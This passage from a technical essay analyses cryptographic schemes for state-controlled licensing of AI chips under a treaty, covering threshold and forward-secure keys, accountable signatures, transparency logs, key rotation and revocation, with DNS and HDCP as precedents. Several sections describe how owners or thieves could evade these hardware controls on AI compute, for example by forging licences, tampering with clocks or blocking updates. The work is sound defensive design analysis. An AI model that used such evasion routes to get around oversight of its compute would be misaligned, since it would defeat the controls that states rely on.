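These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. Shorter periods help until the added risk of using the long-term key more often outweighs the benefit. With these numbers, the best interval is a little over five months. If the signing sessions were a hundred times safer, it would be about 16 days, so states that want very short-lived keys need to make these sessions extremely secure.

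The states could hold fewer sessions by signing a year's certificates at once, but a thief could then steal the stored keys for later months. *Forward-Secure Threshold Signature Schemes* (Abdalla, Miner and Namprempre, 2001) describes a more radical version, which it credits to Ross Anderson. The holders create a key for every future period, certify them all with one extra key, and then destroy the extra key so that nobody can steal it.

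The states could make monthly keys in advance and then destroy the long-term key. Sixty would be enough for chips that last five years. This would limit the largest possible theft, but it would make the system very rigid, because the states couldn't issue a certificate for a run they hadn't planned. A thief who got a quorum of the stored shares would still get the keys for every remaining month.

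### Keys that protect the past

Abdalla and colleagues' main schemes avoid storing a separate key for each period. The public key stays the same, while the holders update the secret each period with a calculation that is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. In a small example using arithmetic modulo 77, the first secret is 2. At the end of each period the holders square the secret and erase the old value, which gives 4, 16, 25 and then 9. A thief who stole 16 would have to find a square root modulo 77 to recover 4. That is easy for anyone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11, but real systems use a number far too large to factor with ordinary computers.

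The holders can do this without putting the secret together. In one scheme, the secret is the product of their shares, so each holder squares its own share, but every holder has to take part in signing. A second scheme uses polynomials and can work without some of the holders. With seven states, it needs five to sign and tolerates only two compromised ones.

With *forward security*, a thief who steals the current secret can't sign for an earlier period. Each signature includes the number of its period, so someone who verifies an old contract can still trust it after a theft. The states could likewise still trust their records of past licences, which the theft of an ordinary key would put in doubt.

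Updating the key this way each period does almost nothing to stop secret training. In the example, a thief who steals 16 can calculate the later values, 25 and 9, as easily as the states can. The thief wouldn't want to forge old licences, since chips already reject them. Abdalla and colleagues observe that a stolen key loses value as fewer periods remain, but a theft in the second year of a five-year key would still give the thief more than three years of licences.

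### Keys that protect the future

Later periods are protected only if the signing machine lacks something it needs to calculate its next key. In a *key-insulated* scheme, a physically secure helper stores the missing part, and the signing machine contacts the helper only when it needs the next key. The simplest example is the certificate scheme above, in which the helper holds the long-term key.

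Dodis and colleagues also give a version without certificates, which resembles Shamir's secret sharing with days in place of states. In a simplified example modulo 17, the signing machine starts with 5, the helper holds 3, and the key for day i is 5 + 3i. Each morning the helper sends the 3 and the machine adds it to the previous key, which gives 8 on day 1 and 11 on day 2. A thief who copies only the 8 can't work out the next day's key, because they don't know that the slope of the line is 3.

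Anyone who steals the keys from two different days can work out the line, and from it every other day's key. With a curve of degree t, the other keys stay safe even if t daily keys are stolen, but the public key gets longer as t grows. In the certificate scheme, the daily keys are unrelated, so stealing any number of them does not reveal the rest.

In the certificate scheme, a thief who breaks into the helper can certify keys at will. Dodis and colleagues fix this by giving the signing machine a second, permanent key of its own and requiring both signatures on every message. In the simplified example, the helper holds the slope but not the starting point, so it can't sign by itself. But a thief who steals the slope, 3, from the helper one year and a daily key several years later can calculate every key.

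*SiBIR* (Itkis and Reyzin, 2002) closes this gap with an *intrusion-resilient* design. The signing machine and a helper, called the home base, each hold one factor of the secret behind all future keys, and they regularly change both factors. For example, working modulo 17, the machine might hold 3 and the base 4, which multiply to 12. The base picks the random number 5, divides its factor by 5 to get 11, and sends the 5 to the machine, which multiplies its own factor by 5 to get 15. The secret is still 12, because 15 × 11 is 165, which leaves a remainder of 12 when divided by 17. A thief who has the machine's old 3 and the base's new 11 gets 33, which leaves 16 instead of 12.

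Itkis and Reyzin's scheme works like the refresh of threshold shares, but between two devices belonging to one holder. A thief has to break into both devices with no refresh in between to get the future keys, and even then can't sign for past periods. Breaking into the signing device alone still lets a thief sign for the current period. The security proof covers attackers who face some restrictions on how they choose their targets. Itkis and Reyzin saw no way for an unrestricted attacker to break the scheme, but couldn't prove there was none.

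Methods like these could fix a serious weakness of the multi-signature design, which is that a thief can collect the states' private keys over many years. If each state gave its signing machine a new key every month, a thief would need three keys from the same month under a three-of-five rule. The chips' stored public keys wouldn't have to change, and each state could replace its monthly keys on its own, without the joint protocol that a threshold refresh requires. With plain certificates, however, a thief could still collect three helpers' long-term keys over the years.

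The system's security depends heavily on how states run the helper. If they keep it in a safe, someone has to open the safe every day to get a new daily key. If it answers requests automatically, it isn't really offline. The helper also has to recognize genuine requests. Dodis and colleagues warn that if the signing machine stores the password for contacting the helper, a thief who breaks in once can use it to request later keys. They suggest having a person enter the password each time.

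Itkis and Reyzin's home base never has to receive messages, only send them, so a state could put it behind a one-way data link. The home base can also send the key material for several periods at once. A state could load the material for all 90 days of a run in one visit to the safe, but a thief who then broke into the signing machine would get all 90 days' material.

Chips would need circuits that support the chosen signature scheme. A security block that can check one ordinary signature could use the same circuit to check a certificate and then a licence, though it would need extra logic to apply the certificate's limits. Itkis and Reyzin's scheme uses a different kind of arithmetic with much larger numbers, which Petrie's compact circuit doesn't support.

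### The chip has to know the date

All of these schemes fail if a chip accepts an expired key. The random number in a licence request doesn't prevent this, because a thief with last year's key can sign today's random number. The chip has to check the key's end date against its own record of the date, which the owner could try to falsify because they control the building, the power supply and most of the computer around the chip.

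An ordinary computer clock therefore can't be trusted for this. *Aurora* (2018), which describes a system for protecting sensitive programs on an untrusted computer, warns that a malicious operating system can control the hardware clocks, which can undermine checks on whether a certificate is still valid. The system reads several hardware clocks directly and can check that their readings are authentic.

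Some processors have a protected timer that the operating system can't change. But *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far people can trust digital clocks, points out that these timers don't include a secure way to set the time from outside. Without one, a timer can measure a week accurately but can't establish which week it is. The timer also needs a battery to keep running while the chip is unplugged. Petrie and Aarne propose a battery to power the tamper sensors in a flexHEG enclosure, and it could also power a clock.

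A counter avoids some of these problems. One of Petrie's variants records each licence by closing an antifuse, a tiny connection that nobody can open again. About 2,000 antifuses would be enough for daily licences over five years. If a block had used 500 licences before the 90-day run, the certificate could cover only licences 501 to 590. The owner couldn't set the count back, even by restarting the chip. A total kept in ordinary memory would return to zero at every restart, so the owner could use the run's whole limit again.

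The range of numbers also protects against sabotage. Without it, a thief who could load licences onto a rival's chip might use up all 2,000 antifuses with tiny allowances and permanently disable the block. But closing an antifuse takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie notes that an attacker might be able to cut off that voltage. The block should therefore confirm that the count has changed before it adds the allowance.

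The counter limits how much computation a stolen per-run key can authorize, but not when the key can be used. If an owner switched off the listed chips at number 500 and kept them in a warehouse, the stolen key could still license them years later. To prevent that, a chip could request the date whenever it starts by sending out a random number, which a group of states would sign together with the date. The chip would then count forward from that date using its own timer.

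An owner could still try to slow the timer. Petrie suggests comparing several clocks on the chip, and he thinks a mismatch should carry a real penalty, such as the loss of the remaining allowance. The states would also have to guard the key that signs dates, because a thief who could forge dates could make an expired per-run key valid again. They would need to keep the date-signing shares away from the licensing machines, or one break-in could expose both sets of shares.

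## Would anyone notice, and could they tell whose shares were used?

A short-lived key limits what a thief can license, but states can act before it expires only if they know about the theft. Copying a share leaves the original in place, so its owner can keep signing with it and may not notice the theft for years, as in Walker's case.

In the threshold-signature design, the states couldn't tell whose shares a thief had used, even from a forged licence. In the small example with the secret 11, States 1, 2 and 3 recover it with the weights 3, −3 and 1. States 3, 4 and 5 would multiply their shares, 14, 1 and 15, by the weights 10, −15 and 6 and add the results. That gives 215, which also leaves a remainder of 11 when divided by 17. The finished signature is the same whichever shares produced the 11, so it doesn't show whose were used.

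The states could not reliably identify the signers by writing their names into each licence before signing it. Boneh and colleagues explain in their work on refresh that a dishonest quorum can write in any names it likes and so blame the licence on other states.

### Signatures that identify the signers

Cryptographers call a threshold scheme *accountable* if anyone can tell from a signature which holders made it, and no group of signers can shift the blame to someone outside the group. The multi-signature design is already accountable, because a chip checks each signature against one state's public key. Bitcoin wallets that need several signatures work the same way. Three ordinary signatures take 192 bytes instead of 64, which is little extra data for five states.

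But states may not want everyone to see how they voted. An owner who could read the signers' names on every licence would soon learn which governments tended to refuse, and could put pressure on them. A spy would learn which states' signing machines were running. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (Boneh and Komlo, 2022) describes a compromise that hides the signers from everyone except the holder of a secret *tracing key*. In outline, the quorum makes an accountable signature and encrypts it so that only the tracing key can open it. The quorum then attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a chip check that the encrypted contents are a valid signature from enough holders without revealing which ones.

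For five states, the simpler of the two efficient versions needs 24 numbers of about 32 bytes each, or about 768 bytes. A chip could easily store that, but Petrie's security blocks would need a different and probably much larger circuit to check the proof.

The states would also have to decide who holds the tracing key. If it leaked, the secret votes would become public, but the thief couldn't forge a licence with it. If someone destroyed it, nobody could trace a forgery. Boneh and Komlo suggest that several parties could hold the tracing key in shares, so the states might require three of five to agree before anyone traced a signature. But then three states that had conspired to license a secret run could block the trace.

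### Naming signers and still refreshing shares

Accountability is hard to combine with refresh, because the multi-signature design identifies each state by a public key that ties it to one private key. Accountability also means that each state would have to keep its own backups. In an ordinary threshold scheme, the other states can restore a lost share, but an accountable scheme has to prevent this, because a quorum that could calculate State 5's share could also frame State 5.

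Boneh and colleagues published the first accountable schemes with refresh. The most general one has two levels. All the states share a long-term key, which they can refresh but which doesn't identify anyone. At the start of each epoch, they:

1. refresh their fragments of the long-term key;
2. create a new set of accountable keys for that epoch;
3. jointly sign the new public key with the long-term key.

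Each licence then contains the epoch's public key, the long-term key's signature on it, and an accountable signature from a quorum. The chip stores only the long-term public key. This arrangement closely resembles the per-run certificates of the last section. For five states, the epoch's key could be five ordinary public keys, which take up 160 bytes. Boneh and colleagues invented a more compact scheme because they wanted it to work for large groups.

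Every state has to sign the new public key, even if three are enough for a licence. If three could sign it alone, they could create all five of the epoch's private keys and then sign as any state. Unanimity prevents this if each state checks that its own key is in the set. But it also lets one state block the next epoch by not taking part, and running the scheme while some holders are offline is still an open problem. If one state permanently lost its fragment of the long-term key, the states could never certify another set of keys.

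A small number of states could use a simpler scheme, which Boneh and colleagues build by combining many joint keys. Five states can form ten different groups of three, and each group could have its own key that works only if all three members sign. The chip would store ten public keys, or 320 bytes, and the key that verified a licence would show which group had signed it. Each state would hold six fragments, one for each group it belongs to. The members of a group can refresh their fragments without changing the public key, so this would work even on chips with keys fixed at the factory. A state that boycotted the refresh would block it for its own six keys but not for the other four. For a treaty among five states this looks more practical than the two-level scheme, but it quickly becomes unwieldy as the number of states grows, and ten-of-twenty would need 184,756 keys.

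The schemes offer two strengths of guarantee. Suppose a signature names States 1, 2 and 3. Under the strong guarantee, there was at least one epoch in which each of the three either signed that message or lost its share to the thief. Under the weak guarantee, each state signed the message or lost its share at some time, but perhaps in different epochs.

The difference between the weak and strong guarantees matters if a thief copied State 1's share in one year and State 2's in another, and later got the shares of States 3, 4 and 5 all at once. The thief can then forge licences under either guarantee. Under the weak one, the thief might be able to put the names of States 1, 2 and 3 on them, although States 1 and 2 had refreshed their shares long before. The two-level scheme and the scheme with a key for each group both provide the strong guarantee, which rules this out. Boneh and colleagues'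 fastest schemes, which adapt Schnorr signatures and another common type called BLS, provide only the weak one. The paper describes an attack on these schemes that breaks the strong guarantee.

### Tracing shares that someone is selling

If an insider offers a share for sale, investigators might catch the leak before anyone forges a licence. *Traceable Secret Sharing and Applications* (Goyal, Song and Srinivasan, 2021) describes a hypothetical buyer who advertises $100 for each share of someone's secret and asks sellers to run their shares through a program that removes anything that could identify the seller. With Shamir's scheme, the victim couldn't prove anything in court even with what the sellers sent, because the dealer who created the shares could have produced the same evidence.

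Goyal and colleagues fix this by giving each share two parts. One contains a secret that only the holder knows, so a dishonest dealer can't frame an honest holder. The other contains a mark that only the dealer knows, which helps trace a seller. Their method needs m to be at least four, so it doesn't cover a three-of-five key. The investigator also needs the material the sellers handed over and details of how the buyer's program works. The shares are large, about eight kilobytes for a 256-bit secret.

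*Traceable Secret Sharing* (Boneh, Partap and Rotem, 2024) describes a method that requires less evidence. It assumes that fewer than m holders hide their shares inside a program and sell it. A buyer who enters the missing shares gets the secret. The investigator only has to buy a copy of the program and test it.

The method works on Shamir's scheme if each holder's position on the curve is random instead of 1, 2, 3 and so on. For example, suppose a two-of-n key uses the line 7 + 3x, modulo 17, and the seller's position is 6, which makes the seller's share 8. The investigator pretends to have a share at position 2. If that share's value is 0, the program outputs 13, and if it is 1, the program outputs 6. The difference is −7, or 10 modulo 17, which is the weight the program gives the investigator's share. That weight always equals p/(p − 2), where p is the seller's position, and only p =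 6 makes it 10. Real positions are random numbers so large that two holders will almost certainly never have the same one.

The limits of this method matter more for a treaty than for a company. If m holders take part, they can calculate the key and sell it, and a bare key doesn't reveal who sold it. Tracing therefore stops working once the thief has enough shares to forge licences. The sellers could also offer an online service that remembers earlier questions, which defeats the test on Shamir shares. Goyal, Jain and Partap showed in *Traceable Secret Sharing Revisited* (2025) that sellers can easily build programs that escape all the earlier tracing guarantees, and they proposed stronger schemes. A foreign intelligence service that has copied a share has no reason to sell it. Tracing is best at deterring custodians who might take a bribe, since they can't be sure that the buyer isn't an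 investigator.

*Secret Sharing with Snitching* (Dziembowski, Faust and colleagues, 2024) addresses the case in which m holders secretly pool their shares. In its scheme, reconstructing the secret takes a huge number of hash calculations. One computer can do these quickly, but several parties who distrust each other can't feasibly do them through a joint protocol. At least one conspirator therefore ends up with proof of the conspiracy and can betray the others. This might make two allied governments more wary of each other. But the scheme gives no protection if one thief holds all m shares, and it is designed for secrets that the holders will eventually open, whereas a signing key should never be reconstructed.

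### Finding a licence that nobody issued

A signature that identifies its signers is useful only to someone who has seen it. A thief would load forged licences onto chips in a hidden building and show them to nobody, so the states would need some way to force disclosure of the licences.

The web has a similar problem, because browsers trust certificates from many authorities and any of them could issue a false certificate for any website. Certificate Transparency puts certificates in public logs, where a site's owner can look for any it didn't request, but this works only if the owner looks. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), an authority called Fina CA issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's best-known addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare heard about them from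 outsiders, and Akamai's *Certificate Chaos and the Case for Automated Posture Management* attributes the delay to Cloudflare's reliance on manual reviews of the logs.

For AI licences, chips would have to reject any licence that wasn't in the log. The log's operator could sign a receipt for each entry, and the chip could check the receipt along with the licence. A thief would then have to publish the forged licence or steal the log's signing key too. But every chip would also depend on the operator as one more signer, so it would be safer to have several logs in rival countries and let chips accept a licence with receipts from any two of them.

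At the rate Petrie assumes, a log of every licence would grow by two billion entries a day, or 400 gigabytes at 200 bytes each. A computer could check them all. States that use a separate key for each run could instead log one certificate per run, and officials could read those themselves. They would then miss forged licences within an approved run, though the certificate already limits those.

With separate signatures, State 2 could check the log for licences that carry its signature but don't appear in its own records. With a threshold key, no state could do this alone, because three others might have signed a licence without it. All five would have to compare records. If only two of them admitted to signing a licence, they would know that one of the states had lost a share or was lying, but not which one.

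A counter in the signing hardware could also expose a copied key. Many of the small security keys people use to log in to websites include a number in each signature and raise it every time. The website stores the latest number. If the next one isn't higher, two copies of the key may be in use, according to Shibboleth, which makes login software. Bradley (2021), in a discussion of the login standard, called the counter an imperfect way to detect copies but the best available. ImperialViolet's *Signature counters* (2023) advises websites to ignore it.

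The method suits websites better than chips, because one website receives the signatures from both copies. If a state's machine and a thief both issued licence number 5,001, the two licences would go to different chips, and neither chip could detect the clash. The clash would be obvious in a shared log, and so would the gap if the thief skipped ahead to number 9,000,000 to avoid a clash.

The states could also compare licences with the work chips have done. If a data center had licences for 60 days of work but its chips had run for 90, someone must have forged licences for the other 30 days or bypassed the licence check. Petrie and Aarne recommend power readings as one source of evidence because they are hard to falsify without altering the hardware, and they suggest combining several independent sources. Even readings accurate to 2% would let a state with a million chips hide the work of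 20,000, and Petrie wants his design to prevent unauthorized use at the scale of 10,000 chips.

This comparison also covers only chips that inspectors can find. Aarne and Petrie warn that an owner could smuggle chips to a secret data center and claim they were lost in transit. A state that hid 1% of a million chips this way would have 10,000. Inspectors should therefore treat a missing shipment as a possible sign of stolen shares, especially if the chips would be useless without a licence.

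### Proving that a state did not sign

States may also need to show that they haven't signed something. In one of Aarne and Petrie's examples, all the approvers agree to install stricter firmware because of new evidence of danger. One of them then secretly signs an extension of the old firmware and keeps using it in some of its data centers. If an extension needs only one signature, the devices there can't detect that a newer version exists.

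Requiring more signatures helps. Any two groups of three among five states have at least one member in common, because 3 + 3 is more than 5. Two conflicting messages therefore can't both get three signatures unless some state signs both or loses control of its share. If the signatures are accountable, comparing the two messages reveals which state's share signed both. Under a two-of-five rule, two separate pairs could sign conflicting messages without any state signing both. An overlap doesn't help, though, if the second message stays secret.

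Petrie and Aarne note that a state can easily prove that it signed an update, by showing the signature. To prove that it didn't, it would probably need evidence from every device that contains its private key. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's key in a flexHEG processor that numbers or dates everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting messages. They leave the details to further research.

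For example, suppose State 1's processor signs the new firmware as message 41 and a secret extension as message 42. The other states could send the processor a random number and have it sign that number together with its current count. If the signed count is 42, State 1 would have to produce the missing message or explain why it can't. The random number would prevent State 1 from replaying an older report.

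The proof fails if even one copy of the key exists anywhere else. The device would have to create the key itself and never release it, so any backups would have to be in similar devices that also reported their counts. The other states would also have to trust the manufacturer, and they might reasonably refuse to trust a device that State 1 made for itself. Inspecting a few devices that hold the long-term key would be much easier than inspecting all the machines that sign licences.

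### When a state blames a thief

A named share shows whose key someone used, but not who used it. Boneh and Komlo give two examples in which the mathematics is the same. When three bank executives approve a fraudulent transfer, the signature identifies the culprits. When a fake web server uses a company's key, tracing identifies the machines that an attacker broke into, whose owners are victims.

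The formal guarantees don't settle the matter either. Under them, a signature won't name an innocent holder, but a holder counts as corrupted if a thief has copied its share. A signature may therefore name a state whose share spies have copied, and the guarantees would still hold.

Suppose inspectors find a hidden data center running on licences that name States 1, 2 and 3. The three may have conspired, or State 1 may have stolen the other two shares. An outsider may have stolen all three, or State 4 may have done so to keep its own name off the licences and set its rivals against one another. State 1 will say that its share was stolen whether or not this is true, and if it was, State 1 may be unable to explain how, as Microsoft was.

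Naming signers could still deter member states. In the earlier example with yearly refreshes, a member had about a 13% chance over ten years of stealing the two other shares it needed. A member that didn't want to use its own share would have to steal three of the other four, which would lower its chance to about 0.5%. But if the other states accept theft as an excuse, the member can use its own share and claim it was stolen, and its chance goes back to 13%.

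The treaty could instead hold each state responsible for every use of its share. This would encourage governments to guard their shares well, but it would also punish victims and reward anyone who framed a rival. States that discovered a theft would have a strong reason to hide it.

Evidence from the signing hardware would help only a little. If State 1's device has no record of the signature, someone used a copy of the key, but State 1 might have made that copy itself before it sealed the device. If the device does have a record, an intruder may have operated it.

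A better rule might be to accept a claim of theft only from a state that reports it promptly. If chips reject licences that aren't in the log, a state whose share was stolen will find its name in the log within days, on a licence it never signed, and will have strong reason to report it. A state that signed the licence itself could claim theft just as quickly, but that would reveal its secret training run to the others.

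## Can a stolen key be replaced or revoked on chips already in use?

If a state reports a theft and the thief may have a quorum of shares, a refresh comes too late, so the states have to rotate the key and revoke the old one so that chips stop accepting it. Both steps require a message to reach every chip, and each chip's owner controls whether it arrives. An honest owner will let the message through, but a thief who owns chips has a reason to block it, because those chips will then keep accepting the stolen key.

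### How a chip switches to a new key

Petrie's security blocks can't switch, because the factory fixes their public key in the circuit. A chip that keeps the key in its firmware can. Combining Petrie's firmware design with the flexHEG reports, a rotation would go as follows:

1. The states create a new key and new shares.
2. A quorum for the current long-term key signs an update that contains the new public key and a version number, such as 8.
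3. The owner loads the update, and the chip checks the signatures against the public key it already has.
4. The chip compares the version number with a counter that can only go up and that now stands at 7.
5. The chip stores the new public key and raises the counter to 8.
6. The chip signs a report of its new version with a private key of its own, and the owner sends the report to the states.

Version 7 still has valid signatures from when its key was safe, so without the counter an owner could reinstall it and go back to the stolen key. Chipmakers usually build such counters from tiny one-way fuses, the same scarce memory in which Petrie would record used licences. At one fuse per version, an update every three months would use 20 fuses in five years, but a weekly update would use 260, which may be more than a chip can spare.

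The counter protects a chip only if its owner has raised it. A chip that has sat in a warehouse since version 5 will still accept version 7, even years later, along with any key that version 7 lists. Petrie therefore wants regulators to check the signed reports rather than assume that owners have updated. Commercial chips already have some of these features. Nvidia's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes, lists rollback protection and key revocation, though Nvidia decides which keys to revoke.

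### Changing the root key of the internet's address book

The domain name system (DNS) is a well-documented case of changing a key on equipment that other people own. Resolvers, the servers that look up internet names for users, can check signatures on the answers they receive, and all the signatures lead back to one root key. PortSwigger's *Important insights gleaned from first-ever root key roll, says ICANN* reports that millions of systems have the public half of this key, and seven people hold parts of a backup of the private half.

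IANA, the service that administers the root key, uses the private key at formal ceremonies, usually four a year. At a typical ceremony, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremonies*, staff and outside representatives use it to sign a set of operational keys, which do the daily signing for three months. A treaty's long-term and per-run keys would divide the work in much the same way. The backup also needs upkeep, and in April 2024 IANA replaced two of the recovery share-holders and reissued the cards they keep.

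The first DNS root key was used for eight years and the second for almost as long, although the official aim was to replace each after about five. *Rolling the root key* (2026), from APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, explains that there is no convenient way to get a new root key onto every resolver quickly.

*Automated Updates of DNS Security (DNSSEC) Trust Anchors* (StJohns, 2007) sets out the standard method for replacing a key that DNS resolvers trust. The operator adds the new public key to a published list and signs the list with the old key. A resolver that sees the new key starts a timer, usually for 30 days. If the new key is still on a validly signed list when the timer ends, the resolver starts to trust it. If the resolver sees a valid list without the new key before then, it stops the timer and has to start again. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and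 Rollovers* explains that some systems instead get the new key in a software update.

ICANN, the organization that coordinates the DNS, planned the first change of the root key for October 2017. Resolvers had recently begun to report which keys they trusted, and the reports were confusing. Wessels and Arends (2026), in *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, recall that some resolvers listed keys never used for the root. Others seemed to have the new key in one report and only the old one in the next, which could happen if several resolvers shared an address. ICANN postponed the change for a year and used the time to contact software developers who had left the new key out of their programs.

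ICANN replaced the DNS root key-signing key (KSK) on 11 October 2018. According to ICANN's *The Recent KSK Rollover Summary and Next Steps* (2018), it had expected some operators to be unprepared however hard it tried to reach them, but most were ready. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption.

The second change was supposed to follow three years later, but the pandemic interrupted the ceremonies. IANA created a key in 2023 but had to retire it unused, because the manufacturer of the security modules that held it was about to stop supporting them. IANA bought modules from another supplier, created a replacement key in April 2024 and published it in the root in January 2025. By March, about 90% of the resolvers that sent reports trusted the new key, and after about 500 days more than 95% did.

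Measurements of users looked far worse, with APNIC finding in April 2026 that fewer than 20% of users whose resolvers check signatures appeared to have the new key. But many resolvers don't support the test. It also relies on a resolver returning an error, and a user's computer often reacts to an error by asking a different resolver, which spoils the result.

The change went ahead on 11 October 2026. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, relays ICANN's announcement that the change had finished as planned and that ICANN was looking into reports of some affected systems. Branscombe's *Key change* (2026) had predicted that most people would never notice. Domain Brief's newsletter article *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found no major outages, but it did find an administrator whose older mail servers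 could no longer look up signed names and a user whose router firmware contained only the old key. The lack of major outages suggests that APNIC's figure was low mostly because the test was weak.

ICANN plans to revoke the old DNS root key on 11 January 2027, and IANA has scheduled the deletion of its private half for that April, three years after creating the successor. States that had lost a quorum of key shares couldn't wait that long. But most of the three years was caution, and a resolver that follows the standard method needs only about 30 days to trust a new key.

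The last few percent of devices that miss a key change would be a bigger problem for a treaty. If 5% of a million chips never took the new key, that would leave 50,000, five times the 10,000 whose unauthorized use Petrie wants to prevent. A resolver's operator has a reason to fix a missed change, because the resolver can no longer check signed names, but a chip that misses the change keeps working for anyone with the stolen key.

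Old keys can also come back into use. Wessels and Arends found that about 3.5% of the reporting resolvers still trusted the first DNS root key in July 2026, although ICANN had revoked it in 2019. APNIC suspects that some operating system updates still contain it. A chip's version counter should prevent old keys from returning this way.

### Who can revoke a key

StJohns explains why the standard requires a revocation to be signed by the key being revoked. Suppose a resolver trusts two keys, A and B, and a thief copies B. If leaving a key off the list were enough to cancel it, the thief could cancel A by using B to sign a list without it. Under the standard's rule, the operator can revoke B because he still has it, but the thief can't revoke A without a copy of A. A resolver that receives a revocation immediately and permanently stops trusting the revoked key.

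The thief could also use B to introduce a new key, C. The resolver waits 30 days before trusting C, and if the operator revokes B in that time, the resolver does not accept C. If the operator notices the theft only after the 30 days, the resolver already trusts C, and only the thief has the private key needed to revoke it. Ronin discovered its theft after six days, which would have been soon enough. Storm-0558 used Microsoft's key for at least a month before anyone noticed.

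Chips that copied this rule would be open to sabotage, because a thief with a quorum of key shares could revoke the states' key. If the chips trusted no other key, they would all stop permanently. A resolver with no trusted key left continues without checking signatures, but a chip can't safely do the same, because anyone with the stolen key could then revoke it to remove the licence requirement.

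### Revocation lists and the HDCP master key

An authority can also publish a list of the keys that devices should reject. HDCP, the system that encrypts video between a player and a television, works this way. Each device has a public number and a set of secret keys. If pirates extract a device's keys, the licensing company adds that device's number to a list distributed with new films, and players refuse to send video to any device on the list.

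The first version of HDCP calculated every device's keys from one secret table, using only multiplication and addition. If the table had the rows (3, 5) and (5, 2), a player with the public numbers (1, 2) would get the secret keys 3·1 + 5·2 = 13 and 5·1 + 2·2 = 9. A television with the public numbers (2, 1) would get 11 and 12. To agree on a key for a film, each device multiplies its secret keys by the other's public numbers and adds the results. The player computes 13·2 + 9·1 = 35, and the television computes 11·1 + 12·2 = 35.

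Someone who extracts the secrets of both devices can work out the table. If its first row is (a, b), then a + 2b = 13 and 2a + b = 11, so a is 3 and b is 5. The second row can be found the same way. HDCP's real table had 40 rows and 40 columns. Scott Crosby, Ian Goldberg and colleagues pointed out in 2001 that the keys of about 40 suitable devices were enough to recover it, so every television in effect held a share of the master key under a 40-of-n rule.

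In September 2010 someone anonymously published the whole table, and Intel, which had developed HDCP, confirmed it was genuine. Anyone could then calculate working keys for a device number that wasn't on the list, and switch to another number if that one was added later. The industry couldn't change the table without cutting off the players and televisions people already owned.

A list of revoked per-run keys would fail in the same way if a thief had a quorum for the long-term key, because the thief could certify a new per-run key for each one the states cancelled. But such a list could work well while the long-term key is safe. A thousand entries of 32 bytes each would take 32 kilobytes, which is little for a flexHEG processor but too much for a security block. States could instead number their certificates and have each chip store the lowest number it will accept. That takes only a few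 bytes, but raising the number would also cancel older certificates for honest runs, which the states would have to reissue.

HDCP's revocation lists reached players because people wanted to watch new films. Similarly, a licence could name the latest revocation list, and the chip could reject the licence until it had that list. Owners who need genuine licences would then have to install the list. But an owner with a stolen quorum of key shares could forge licences that named an old list.

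### Keys that nobody can change

In 2023 a ransomware group published files stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI. The security company Binarly found that the files included private keys for Intel Boot Guard, covering more than 100 MSI products. When a computer starts, Boot Guard checks its firmware using a public key whose fingerprint the computer's maker has burned into fuses in the hardware. MSI can use new keys in new products, but it can't change the fuses in computers it has already sold. For as long as those computers work, they will treat firmware signed with the leaked keys as genuine.

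PKfail, a similar failure that Binarly reported in 2024, was easier to repair. Hundreds of computer models had shipped with a test key marked as untrustworthy, and its private half had leaked. The public key was in rewritable memory, so a firmware update from the manufacturer could replace it, provided owners installed the update.

Petrie's security blocks have fixed keys, like the MSI computers. A changeable key is better only if the states can keep control of the changes.

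### A thief can sign updates too

A thief with enough shares of the update key to sign updates can produce a version 8, and so can the states. Both would carry valid signatures, so the chip will accept whichever arrives first. Governments could publish the fingerprint of the genuine version so that honest owners could check an update before installing it, but a thief would always install the false version first on their own chips. The version counter doesn't help, because the thief can give a false update the highest possible number, leaving no higher number for a genuine one.

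States can limit this danger by requiring more signatures for an update than for a licence. If licences need three of five shares and updates need all five, a thief with three licence shares can forge licences but can't stop the states from installing a new licence key. This helps only if each state keeps its licence share and its update share apart.

If every state must sign an update, a state that has stolen key shares can block the update that would replace the key. Suppose State 1 has stolen enough licence shares to authorize its own secret training run. The other four states want to replace the licence key, but State 1 can refuse to sign the update, or spend months objecting to the evidence.

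With the varying thresholds that Petrie and Aarne suggest, a treaty could let four of five states replace the licence key and require all five for any other change. State 1 would then need an ally to block the replacement. But the same rule would let four states falsely claim a theft and leave the fifth without a share of the new key. The treaty could reduce that risk by letting the emergency update activate only a key that all five states had created together in advance.

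### An owner can refuse the update

StJohns notes that in the DNS, the resolver's owner decides whether to accept new keys. This is reasonable because the signatures protect the owner and the owner's users. But AI licences are meant to restrain the owner, who may prefer the stolen key. StJohns also admits that an attacker who intercepts one resolver's messages can hide a revocation from it. The owner of an AI chip can hide a revocation from the chip by leaving it disconnected.

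Aarne and Petrie consider a system in which chips report their firmware version and states retaliate against owners who are late to update. If chips could return to an older version, an owner could report the new one and then switch back. If they couldn't, a state could delay updating until every other state had updated, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules.

For revocation to be effective, the chip therefore has to stop by itself unless it receives something new that the thief can't forge. That way, revocation doesn't depend on the owner delivering a message.

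### How long a theft can last

If chips need regular permission to keep working, the longest time that an owner can break the rules is

time to detect + time to agree + remaining validity.

Suppose an owner gets genuine licences for a forbidden training run by deceiving the states, much as the Bybit thieves deceived the signers. The states need 30 days to notice and 14 days to agree on a response. With daily licences, the chips would stop within another day, at most 45 days after the run began. With three-month licences, they could continue for another 90 days, until day 134. If the states noticed after six days, the totals would be 21 days with daily licences and 110 with three-month ones.

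Shorter licences require more frequent signing. For the million chips in Petrie's estimate, daily licences would require about 11,600 signatures a second, compared with about 130 for three-month licences. The blocks also measure licences in operations rather than days, so an owner can make a chip's final licence last longer by pausing the chip.

With forged licences, the last term of the sum changes to how much longer the chip will accept the key. It makes no difference whether each licence lasts a day or three months, because a thief with a licence quorum can sign a new one whenever the old one runs out. The table covers the case where the thief can't sign updates and the chips have five years of use left.

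| What the owner has | Days to detect | Days to agree | Remaining validity | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine daily licences | 30 | 14 | 1 day | 45 days |
| Genuine three-month licences | 30 | 14 | 90 days | 134 days |
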